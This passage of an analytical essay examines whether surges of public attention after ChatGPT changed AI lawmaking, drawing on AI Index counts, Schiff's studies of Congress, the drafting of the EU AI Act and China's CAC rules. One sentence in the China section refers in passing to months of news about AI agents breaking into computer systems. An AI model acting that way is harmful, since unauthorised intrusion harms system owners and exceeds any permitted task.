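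Meanwhile, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries and territories kept rising, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21 per cent.

### Why two editions of one report disagree

The drop from 40 laws in 2024 to 11 in 2025 in the last two rows of the table reflects a change in how laws were counted, not a collapse in national AI lawmaking. The 2025 edition searched the legislative databases of 114 countries for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and takes its data from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the newer method as automated searches for several terms, including "machine learning", combined with AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks.

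The choice of countries explains much of the difference. Portugal and Belgium, which have 38 laws between them in the 2025 edition, are not G20 members in their own right. But the totals also changed for countries that appear in both editions. Russia went from 20 laws to 5, and Japan from 4 to 10. The United States had 27 laws for 2016 to 2024 in the older edition and 25 for 2016 to 2025 in the newer one.

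The G20 figures show growth since 2016, but little sign that it is continuing. The country totals in the 2026 edition add up to 96 laws. With none in 2016, the average for 2017 to 2025 is 10.7 a year, so the 2025 total of 11 was about average. Unless the annual total jumped from zero to about 11 in 2017, at least one year between 2016 and 2025 must have had more laws than 2025.

The state figures are more consistent. The totals for the fifty states add up to 265 laws for 2016 to 2024 in the older edition and 416 for 2016 to 2025 in the newer one. The difference of 151 nearly matches the 150 laws reported for 2025. The method changed slightly here too, because the older edition also counted laws from MultiState's tracker that never used the phrase "artificial intelligence", but this doesn't seem to have affected the series much.

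### Why growth is not yet clustering

State AI laws became much more common after ChatGPT drew a surge of public attention, but they would also have become more common if legislatures had only been responding to the technology's spread. A hypothetical example shows how much a test for clustering depends on the number of laws that would be expected during surges even if attention had no effect.

Suppose a parliament passes 20 AI laws over several years, and surges cover 25 per cent of the time in which it votes. If surges make no difference, about 5 of the laws should fall inside them. Suppose that 9 do. If each law has the same chance of falling in a surge and the laws are independent of one another, the probability that exactly k of them do so is

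P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k laws out of 20. Adding up the probabilities for every k from 9 to 20 gives about 0.04. Many researchers would accept that as evidence of clustering.

Now suppose that this parliament always passes most of its laws, on any subject, just before the summer, and that the surges happened to come in those months. Surges still cover 25 per cent of the voting time, but 40 per cent of all votes fall inside them. The expected number of AI laws in surges rises to 8, and the probability of 9 or more is about 0.40, so the same nine laws are no longer evidence of a link between attention and AI legislation.

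Growth in the number of laws can mislead in the same way. If the number of AI laws passed each year rises from 5 to 10, 20 and then 40, a surge in attention covering the last six months takes up one eighth of the four-year period. If laws pass evenly within each year, the surge contains 20 of the 75 laws, or 27 per cent, even if it caused none of them.

The formula also assumes that laws are independent, which they often aren't. Legislatures copy one another's bills, and governors sign several at once. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced together that he had signed three bills on election deepfakes. If the 20 laws in the invented case came in ten pairs, and both laws in a pair always passed at the same time, at least five pairs would have to fall in surges for at least 9 laws to do so. The probability of that is about 0.08, even with the original 25 per cent.

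This is a serious problem for the American evidence. All fifty states experienced the same ChatGPT surge, so the growth in their laws is closer to one observation than to fifty. A better test would cover many surges, in countries where attention rose at different times, and compare when legislatures passed AI laws with when they passed laws on other subjects. The yearly totals above are too coarse for this test because most surges last much less than a year.

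The yearly counts of state AI laws give a hint about the lag between attention and legislation. State legislatures passed 49 AI laws in 2023, when they did much of their work during the surge in attention. The number jumped to 131 in 2024, in the first sessions that began after the surge. A researcher who assumed no lag would treat most of the 2024 laws as evidence against the influence of attention, while one who assumed a one-year lag would treat them as evidence for it. I would guess that the one-year lag is closer to the truth, because a legislator who first worried about AI in March 2023 often had to wait until the next session to get a bill through. But I made that guess after seeing the counts, so they can't be used to test it.

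### What the calendar does to the state figures

The legislative calendar also distorts comparisons between years. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* points out that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota don't follow the usual pattern of sessions. Their legislatures normally meet only in odd-numbered years. Comparing the state totals in the two editions of the AI Index shows that Texas passed 12 AI laws in 2025, North Dakota 9, Montana 8 and Nevada 2, which together make up 31 of the year's 150.

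Four states had no regular sessions in 2024. In the other 46, Stanford HAI's count of AI laws fell from 131 in 2024 to 119 in 2025. MultiState's count for those states probably still rose, from 99 to about 113. That estimate is rough because it subtracts Stanford HAI's 31 laws for the four states from MultiState's 2025 total of 144.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. The number of states with a new AI law fell by a larger proportion, from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal efforts to block state AI laws may have held some states back.

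That may be right, but four of the ten missing states could be the ones that had no regular session. Their legislatures had finished by July 2025, so subtracting their 31 laws from the earlier figure leaves about 90. On this rough basis, the apparent decline becomes an increase, with the remaining states passing about a fifth more AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

California causes a different problem because it acts late in the year. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the state's legislature passed a batch of AI bills at the end of its 2026 session, as it had in 2025. By mid-September, Newsom had signed several and had yet to decide on the rest. The signatures therefore fall in autumn 2026, one of the possible but unconfirmed surges in attention, but they would have fallen in autumn anyway. Most other states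 had finished by July, so any effect of that autumn's news on their laws should appear mainly in 2027.

Bill introductions are becoming less useful as a measure. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a trade association of technology companies, reports that nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation. When almost every legislature introduces AI bills every year, the presence of a bill can't distinguish a surge in attention from a lull.

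### Does the public lead Congress, or follow it?

Yearly counts can't show whether lawmakers react to the public or the public reacts to lawmakers. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff tried to find out using weekly data from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to identify messages on three themes: innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition with other countries. A message could belong to more than one theme.

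Two series that both rise over time will look related even if neither affects the other. To deal with this, Schiff used a regression with ARIMA errors, a standard method for series in which each value depends on earlier ones. For the main comparison, it can be written as

Cₜ = βPₜ + nₜ, where nₜ − nₜ₋₁ = εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

Cₜ is the number of congressional tweets about AI in week t, Pₜ is the number of public tweets, and nₜ is whatever the public tweets don't explain. The second equation uses week-to-week changes, which removes a steady drift. It also lets each change depend on that week's random shock, εₜ, and the previous week's. The coefficient β measures how much congressional and public tweeting moved together within a week.

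| Public tweets and congressional tweets | Extra congressional tweets a week | Change from baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The figures show the change associated with a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets. News coverage had a smaller association with Congress, at 13.1 per cent for AI in general. A similar rise in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4 per cent more public tweets.

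A relationship within a single week doesn't show whose attention changed first, so Schiff also used vector autoregression, which predicts each of the three series from the values of all three in the previous two weeks. Public attention still predicted later attention in Congress and accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of its variation. Attention in Congress did not appear to influence public attention. The estimate for the New York Times was borderline.

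Schiff concluded that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but had no special influence on ethics. The conclusion about ethics has weaker support than the rest. The ethics estimate was positive but less certain, and it differed from the innovation estimate by 0.20 tweets a week. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be chance. The study doesn't show whether members of Congress listened to the public on ethics.

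Ethics did rise from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half during those years. Among the public tweets it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8, so a wave of ethical concern on Twitter probably didn't draw members of Congress to the subject.

A product launch or scandal could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week, and Schiff warns against reading the results as causal. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public that includes many enthusiasts and professionals. The data end three years before ChatGPT. The study also measures tweets rather than laws, and the increase it finds is only one or two tweets a week.

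An earlier study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues, which Schiff discusses, found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, though more attentive groups had a modest influence. The two studies' results may be compatible, since people who tweet about AI are probably closer to an attentive group than to the general public.

### From talk to votes

In Kingdon's framework, attention is not enough to produce a law; a proposal must also be ready. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics in their general statements, but mostly proposed research funding, a larger technical workforce and better access to data. The events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits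 or geopolitical rivals. Broad ethical aims often failed to become specific proposals. Schiff tentatively attributes this to doubts about whether solutions would meet two of Kingdon's tests for a proposal, technical feasibility and acceptability to policymakers.

If those documents are a fair guide, the federal government had more worked-out plans for promoting AI than for restricting it when public attention surged after ChatGPT's release. That may help explain why Congress held many hearings but passed few laws, although divided parties and a crowded agenda would have produced much the same result.

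*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), a field experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, gives firmer evidence of cause and effect, though on a narrower question. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy and varied the content at random. Stories and expert information increased engagement with the material by about the same amount. Random assignment rules out a news event as the explanation. But the experiment tested messages from an organisation rather than a surge in public attention, and clicking on a link does not commit a legislator to act.

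Research on other subjects suggests that attention may not speed up the final vote. In *Putting on the Brakes or Pressing on the Gas?* (2012), Michelle Wolfe found that greater media attention was associated with slower passage of US legislation. News coverage can bring in new participants and objections, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of how conflict spreads. A surge in attention could therefore increase the number of AI bills while delaying those already close to passing.

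Economic conditions may also explain the timing. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* that states adopted fewer AI policies when inflation and unemployment were higher. Legislators may have less time for AI when voters are worried about prices and jobs, or they may fear that new rules will discourage investment.

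American inflation peaked at about 9 per cent in June 2022 and fell to about 3 per cent a year later, so economic pressure on state legislatures eased just as ChatGPT drew their attention to AI. Both changes should lead to more AI laws in 2023 and 2024, and national yearly totals can't separate their effects. Comparing states might, if some had high unemployment or inflation that fell slowly while their residents followed the same national news about AI.

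## What did the ChatGPT surge change in the EU's AI Act?

The European Union had been working on its AI Act for nineteen months when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the Act shows how a surge in public attention can affect a law already under way. Comparing the dated drafts suggests that the surge changed what the Act covers more than when it passed. However, this is only one case, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the surge.

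The main change concerned general-purpose AI models. In April 2021, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed rules that depended on what an AI system was used for. A system for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. A model that could do both jobs, and thousands of others, had no obvious place in this scheme.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
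|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Mostly outside the Act |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some duties, if the system could serve a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council position | High-risk requirements, for the Commission to adapt later |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties on foundation models, written into the Act |
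| 28 November 2023 | Spanish draft | Duties on all models, and more above 10²⁶ training operations or 10,000 business users |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Duties on all models, with exemptions for open-source ones, and more above 10²⁵ operations |

### What governments drafted before ChatGPT

The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, must both agree to EU laws of this kind. Each adopts its own position before the two negotiate. A different country chairs the Council every six months and edits its draft, so the table has Slovenian, French and Spanish versions.

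In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the campaign group he works for, the Future of Life Institute, warned about the gap as early as August 2021, in a public consultation. He treats the Slovenian draft of that November as the first official hint that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. That reading is generous, because the draft's new Article 52a left these systems outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

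France reversed this six months later. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes three new articles that gave providers some duties if their systems could serve a high-risk use. The Czech presidency then kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the details to the Commission. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that the presidency sent out its final draft on 11 November 2022. ChatGPT was released nineteen days later, and ministers adopted the Council position six days after that, on 6 December. Dating the Council's rules by that vote would place them in the surge, although officials had written them during a probable lull.

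The Council of the EU (2022) explained in a press release that, under this position, some of the requirements for high-risk AI would also apply to general-purpose systems. But the Commission would first have to consult, carry out a detailed impact assessment and adopt an implementing act, which is a detailed rule made under an existing law. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach.

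The EU would probably have regulated general-purpose AI to some extent without ChatGPT, though later and after more study, so the surge can't explain why the Act covered it at all.

### What Parliament added

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, about six weeks after Italy lifted its temporary block on ChatGPT. Article 28b of that position covered foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt for their own products. The Council had wanted to regulate systems that might be put to high-risk uses, whereas Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves before anyone built them into a system. Parliament also put the requirements directly into the Act without waiting for the Commission to work them out.

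Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) considered the timing fortunate, because the EU's slow, multistage procedure meant Parliament was still deliberating when ChatGPT exposed the gap in the proposal. This is a fair defence of slow lawmaking, although the Council's drafts show that officials already knew about the gap.

The surge seems to have changed Parliament's text without changing how members talked about AI. A study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, summarized in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026), found that Parliament's narratives stayed remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024 and that ChatGPT had little effect on them. Members had long presented AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern, and they apparently applied the same belief to ChatGPT. That doesn't fit very well with Baumgartner and Jones's account, which expects a burst of lawmaking to follow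 a change in a subject's public image. But members could have changed their minds about particular articles while their broad narratives stayed the same.

### How negotiators settled the compute threshold

Parliament and the Council negotiated in "trilogues", meetings that the Commission also attends. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) lists trilogues on 14 June, 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October 2023, before the final one. In the October meetings, negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter rules for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy then opposed comprehensive rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes this to pressure from their domestic AI companies and reports that the three governments preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct.

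A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Spain sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise the next day, eight days before the final trilogue. The compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), introduced a category of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. A model would be presumed to have such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. In the same note, Spain asked the ambassadors to accept a new AI Office within the Commission to enforce the rules.

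By 7 December the threshold was 10²⁵, a tenth of the earlier figure. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes the news site Euractiv, which had seen the new text. Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*, reported the same day that negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models during a session of about 22 hours. The negotiators therefore had about six weeks after the October trilogue to design the tiers. The number in the official draft changed within nine days, though someone may have suggested 10²⁵ informally before then.

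A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the final threshold.

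Spain's draft gave no derivation for 10²⁶, though an American executive order had used the same figure for its reporting rule a month earlier. Probably no model on the market at the time had been trained with that much computing, so the extra duties would at first have depended on the draft's other tests, such as having 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Even a threshold of 10²⁵ caught very few models. In a statement on 9 December, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called the duties "fairly comprehensive and good" but the threshold too high, since to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially exceeded the threshold. Estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too, and perhaps a handful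 of others were as well.

Other parts of the text also changed in those few days. Spain had proposed that every provider of a general-purpose model evaluate it by standardised methods, but the final Act requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk. Negotiators also exempted most open-source models from much of the chapter, although Spain had only asked the ambassadors for their views on this idea.

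CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, had objected on 24 November to adding new provisions at this stage, arguing that evidence-based and participatory policymaking becomes impossible in a trilogue. The history of the threshold supports that complaint, but it is weaker for the subject as a whole, which had been in Council drafts for two years and in Parliament's position for almost six months. A badly chosen threshold is also easier to correct than most legal mistakes, because Spain's draft already let the Commission update the number, designate models below it, and hear a company's argument that a model above it posed no systemic risk.

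### Did the surge speed up the Act?

There is little sign that the ChatGPT surge changed the AI Act's timing. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Table.Media described the Council as fully on schedule. The deadline that mattered in late 2023 was the European election of June 2024. The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) pointed out that without a deal in December, the law might have had to wait until after the vote.

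If anything, the new chapter put the deal at risk. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* says the dispute over general-purpose AI threatened the whole Act. This fits Wolfe's finding that laws pass more slowly when they get more media attention. But a disagreement about bans on police uses of AI, a subject that had been in the proposal since 2021, outlasted that dispute and was still unresolved when the 22-hour session ended. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks in total.

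Parliament held the decisive vote in March 2024, well after the date usually given for the end of the ChatGPT surge. The Act began in what was probably a lull, gained a new chapter during and after the surge, and passed at a time when the available data don't show whether there was a surge or a lull.

### What the negotiators left for later

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to take effect in stages through August 2027. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. Negotiators had set out what companies must achieve but left others to work out much of the detail after the election, well after the surge.

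For high-risk AI, the detail was supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical specifications written by European standards bodies. A company that follows them has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the law. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

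The Act relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office organised the drafting, which involved nearly a thousand participants. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties applied. Uuk reports that more than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

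The code gives companies less legal protection than it would have under Spain's draft. Under that draft, companies that followed an approved code would have been presumed to comply. Under the final law, only companies that follow harmonised standards get that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

Uuk sees the code as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) similarly describe the chapter as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they question how enforceable, democratically legitimate and future-proof it is. Detail left for later can also arrive after it is needed. PubAffairs Bruxelles points out that the Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices only after the prohibitions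 had begun to apply.

### How the EU postponed part of its own law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act before most of the high-risk rules applied. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the proposed dates, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final ones.

| Duty | Original date | Proposed date | Final date |
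|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

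The dates for the duties on general-purpose models and the existing bans did not change, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Parliament and the Council cut the extra time for marking content from six months to four. They also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

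Some changes went beyond dates. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. They also exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act, leaving the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

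The delay will have some permanent effects. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original date for listed uses, but now it may never have to.

The Omnibus was also a hurried law, so legislators can evidently rush without a surge in public attention. In April 2026, governments were still negotiating five topics, including the new bans and the extra time for marking (Council of the EU, 2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates the Council's final adoption to 29 June and publication to 24 July. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk AI. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* calls this time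 pressure partly self-inflicted, because the EU had set the deadline itself.

### Haste, late standards or lobbying?

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting of the original proposal, supports the critics who blame haste. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article on Silicon Continent, a blog that advocates much lighter EU regulation, reports a newspaper interview he gave in September 2025. He said ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and that lawmakers wanted to pass something quickly before their terms ended. Mazzini knows the Act very well, but he was criticising a chapter that others had added to his draft. Uuk has the opposite interest because he helped shape the general-purpose provisions he defends.

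In the Omnibus, legislators delayed the high-risk rules, which date from the 2021 proposal, but kept the dates for the general-purpose chapter, which they had largely written after ChatGPT. That choice is better evidence than either man's opinion, because one would expect the opposite if haste after ChatGPT had been the main problem. Silicon Continent concedes that the high-risk categories and the complicated enforcement system predate the rush. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the general-purpose duties affect far fewer companies and already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so postponing them would have meant suspending them.

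Legislators could also have rushed the whole Act for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law", the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner says in GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*. That ambition might help explain why legislators chose dates that the standards bodies could not meet.

Late standards are the official reason for the delay, and the dates support it. Without the Omnibus, the high-risk rules would have applied in August 2026 with no harmonised standard available. Companies could still have tried to comply in other ways, because following a standard is optional. The European Commission also blamed missing guidance and delays in designating national authorities. Governments and the Commission were responsible for much of this lateness, so they were partly excusing themselves when they cited it as a reason to postpone.

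Concern about competitiveness was just as visible. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written a report on Europe's economy for the Commission, called for the EU to suspend the high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks. The Commission proposed the Omnibus two months later, and IAPP attributes part of the political pressure to Draghi's report and the global AI race. Late standards can justify new dates, but they don't explain why legislators weakened the duty on staff training or narrowed the definition of a safety component. Most plausibly, the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and the campaign for competitiveness helped determine its length and what else went into the bill.

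Even so, business did not get everything it wanted. Draghi had asked for a suspension with no end date, but the legislators set one. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time.

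## How does the timing compare in Asia, the Americas and the United Kingdom?

The EU had a draft AI Act when ChatGPT came out, but its Parliament didn't hold the decisive vote until more than fifteen months later. China issued a binding rule on generative AI in just over seven months. Several other governments were slower than both, and some passed no general AI law. They all saw the same surge in attention abroad at about the same time, so attention alone can't explain the differences.

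### How Chinese agencies make rules without a vote

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, but ministries can issue binding "departmental rules" on their own. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the Legislation Law gives this power to cabinet-level ministries and commissions, and to other regulators directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. A 2023 amendment made clear that national laws can give other bodies the same power. Departmental rules rank below laws, and they can add to people's duties only if a law or a State Council measure provides a basis. An AI rule therefore begins by citing existing statutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, cites the Cybersecurity Law.

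The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that belongs to both the Communist Party and the government, has written most of China's AI rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the process. One of the CAC's bureaus drafts each rule with advice from academics, think tanks and companies, and may consult more than a hundred experts. The draft goes to the agency's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC publishes it for comment, revises it, sends it to the ministries again and issues the final version, sometimes with other agencies as co-signatories. No legislature votes at any stage, so the closest equivalent to a decisive vote is the signing of the final version.

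An agency puts "interim" in a rule's title when it expects to revise the rule, but companies still have to obey it. Sheehan thinks Chinese regulators often rush out a rule on purpose, see which parts work, and then issue another that clarifies or extends it.

Counts of national laws leave out all of this. China is one of the most active AI regulators in the world, but Stanford HAI credits it with only one AI law between 2016 and 2025, the same number as India and Canada, compared with 17 for South Korea.

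Attention is also harder to interpret in China, because the party controls much of the press. Sheehan uses the frequency of a term in state-run newspapers as a rough proxy for the party's interest in a subject, and some of that coverage prepares the public for a policy. In September 2017, the website of the People's Daily ran three articles in three days attacking recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and stories that users see. The CAC published draft rules on these algorithms in August 2021. A researcher could record this as a surge followed by a law, although officials were responsible for both. ChatGPT's release is a better test because Chinese officials did not choose its date.

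### China's rules before and after ChatGPT

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, on 28 January 2022. It signed the final version with two ministries on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release, and the rules applied from 10 January 2023. A researcher who sorted laws by application date would place them in the ChatGPT surge and might well mistake them for a response to it.

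The rules were also broad enough to cover chatbots, partly, it seems, because of corporate lobbying. Chinese regulators had been worrying about deepfakes, mostly face-swapping. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term and described many harmless uses for the technology. The CAC adopted the term, along with a definition that included generated text. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have helped make the regulation broader than the company wanted, though he allows that officials might have been planning a wide scope anyway.

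The CAC responded to ChatGPT by publishing draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the chatbot's release (Huang, Toner and colleagues, *Translation*, 2023). According to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the consultation ended in May, seven agencies issued the final measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The draft became a signed rule in 90 days, compared with 301 for deep synthesis.

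The agency could move this fast partly because it had made similar rules before. Its earlier regulations had created a registry where companies file details of their algorithms, and the new measures reused it. This fits Kingdon's account, except that the solution already available consisted more of tools and experienced staff than of a finished text. Most studies of policy windows would look only for the text.

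The final measures were milder than the draft. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the April version would have made developers guarantee that everything a model learned from or produced was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no company could realistically do. Scholars published suggestions for softening it, and companies lobbied quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released a limited version of its own chatbot a month before the draft. The July text included many of the suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, signed second after the CAC, and the order of signatures in China indicates influence.

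The last of these rules requires companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in a file's metadata. The deep synthesis rules had already required labels on some content, and the new text filled in the details. Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) shows that the draft was out in September 2024, with comments due by 14 October. DeepSeek released the model that made it famous four months after the draft, so it is unlikely to have prompted the rules. China published the final version on 14 March 2025, about two months after the model's release, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025). Singer and Sheehan list the rules as the signature policy of the period that began with DeepSeek's success.

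Technical guidance came out steadily in between, without needing a surge in public attention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists a safety framework drafted in September 2024, emergency guidelines drafted that December, a standard covering 31 kinds of risk in April 2025, and updates to the framework and the guidelines in September 2025. Enforcement was slower. In mid-2025, almost two years after the generative AI measures took effect, the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced that it was investigating three companies for restoring services it had ordered offline. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) calls this the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator penalising domestic AI firms under these rules.

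### The general law that China has not passed

China's legislature has moved much more slowly than its agencies. Geopolitechs reports that the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to prepare for the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped it and referred only to advancing legislation for AI's "sound development". The legal scholar Zhang Linghan denied that this meant a loss of urgency, pointing out that other laws, such as the amended Company Law, had dropped out of annual plans and still passed.

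The Standing Committee voted on AI once in this period, in the same year that the legislature put off a general AI law. On 28 October 2025, the committee approved an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that added one article on AI and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025).

On 3 November 2026, an NDRC official promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) also reports that China still has no dedicated national AI law. Public attention may have been surging at the time, after months of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems, but the timing alone does not show that attention prompted the promise.

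But officials had been saying much the same all year. In March, the head of the Standing Committee said it would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised the State Council's agenda for the year, which included faster work on a comprehensive law. The NDRC itself made the promise on 31 July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The autumn's events may have raised the law's priority, but it was already on the agenda. A promise to speed up the law is also not one of the four dates.

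### Does confidence explain China's timing?

Singer and Sheehan explain Chinese AI policy by how strong the leadership thinks the country's technology is and how well the economy is doing, rather than by public attention. The party tightens control when both look good and loosens it when both look bad. In 2021, when the economy grew 8.4 per cent and Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, the CAC wrote its first algorithm rules. After growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and ChatGPT's release showed that Chinese companies were behind, the government softened its generative AI measures and delayed the general law.

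If they are right, a surge in attention can make rules arrive sooner but also weaken them, because the same event causes alarm about both the technology and falling behind. The generative AI measures are good evidence for this, since they became weaker between the April and July texts.

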